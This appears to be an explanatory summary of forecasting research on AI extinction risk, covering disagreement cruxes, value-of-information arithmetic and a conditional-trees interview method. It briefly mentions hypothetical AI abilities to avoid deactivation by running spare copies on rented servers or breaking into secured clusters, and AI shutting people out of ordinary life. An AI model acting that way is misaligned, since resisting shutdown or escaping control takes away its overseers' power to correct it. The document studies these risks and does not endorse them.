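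A reader of the team's online summary objected that "avoiding deactivation" could mean very different things. An AI could make itself hard to switch off by keeping spare copies running on rented servers. Breaking into secured private computing clusters and running there would be far more serious, and the reader thought this much harder than the other abilities on the list. Under the detailed criteria, evaluators largely decide what counts as success and can use realistic tests as well as real-world evidence.

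This is a serious problem for a shared crux because a skeptic might picture an AI that barely meets the criteria, while a worried participant might picture one that governments can't stop. They would then give different forecasts even if they would react the same way to the same event. One skeptic, James, said that the abilities might exist only in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Splitting the question into an easier and a harder version would have helped.

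### Why no single question closes the gap

The skeptics' forecasts were so low that they couldn't expect them to change much without contradicting themselves. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, they can give at most a 0.5% chance that it will reach 20%, the median final forecast among concerned participants.

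More generally, Yael can't expect her own forecast to fall on average, because if she did, she should lower it now. The average gap after the METR question is still about 22.7 points if the chance of a yes is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, and about 20.9 points if it is 15%, as Blake thinks. The expected narrowing comes from giving weight to Blake's estimate of that chance.

Answering a question can therefore resolve a large disagreement only if two people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In the team's imaginary example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether the growth happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

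Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants often disagreed about what an event would mean as well as how likely it was, and much of what worried them would happen after 2030. Several cruxes together might change people's minds more than any one of them, but the team didn't ask for forecasts that combined them. So the study is good evidence that no single question is decisive, but weaker evidence that the next few years won't matter.

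Some questions would probably increase disagreement. The one with the largest effect was whether three of five well-known alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates of the risk. The middle pair's disagreement would grow by about 10% on average. The estimate of Riley, the pair's concerned member, would fall from 30% to 15% after a yes and rise to 33.8% after a no, while that of Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

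### How far to trust the answers

These measurements depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is little evidence that they do. The quick and slow versions of the same question sometimes gave very different results. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which implies that the disasters would lower their forecast. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet several members lowered theirs during the project because policymakers had started paying attention.

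Another quick question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem: the Collatz conjecture, or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, with medians of 20% and 10%. Neither group expected the answer to change their forecasts much. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics' were 0.12% and 0.10%. The best check on answers like these would be to return to the forecasters as the questions resolve and see whether they change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this for their own later study.

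### Conditional trees

The cruxes in the disagreement study came from debate between opponents. *Conditional Trees*, which Morris also co-wrote, tested a more systematic way to find them. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as the population falling below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot.

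The interviewers could then suppose that one of these events had happened and ask what would matter next. Repeating this produces a tree in which each branch is a possible future with its own estimate of the risk. An event's 10% chance could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree, so the method can reach important questions about events that would look too unlikely on their own.

The team turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view. The team then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, they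 were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The best question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and society responding badly, with a mean of 6.34% of the maximum VOI. Another, at 3.55%, was about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life on a large scale, for example by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. The best platform question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, managed 0.28%. (These are means, so they aren't directly comparable with the medians from the disagreement study, where one person with a very informative crux has less effect.)

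The comparison favored the interview questions in one respect, because the team chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people often forecast things because they find them interesting, not because they reveal anything about extinction. A harder test would compare the interview questions with the most informative ones forecasters could write in an afternoon. The interviews were expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter ones that each produce only one or two finished questions.

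Eight fairly skeptical superforecasters also rated the questions. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm from AI, but the experts valued questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did. The team treats this difference as weak evidence because the samples were so small, though much the same split appeared in the disagreement study.
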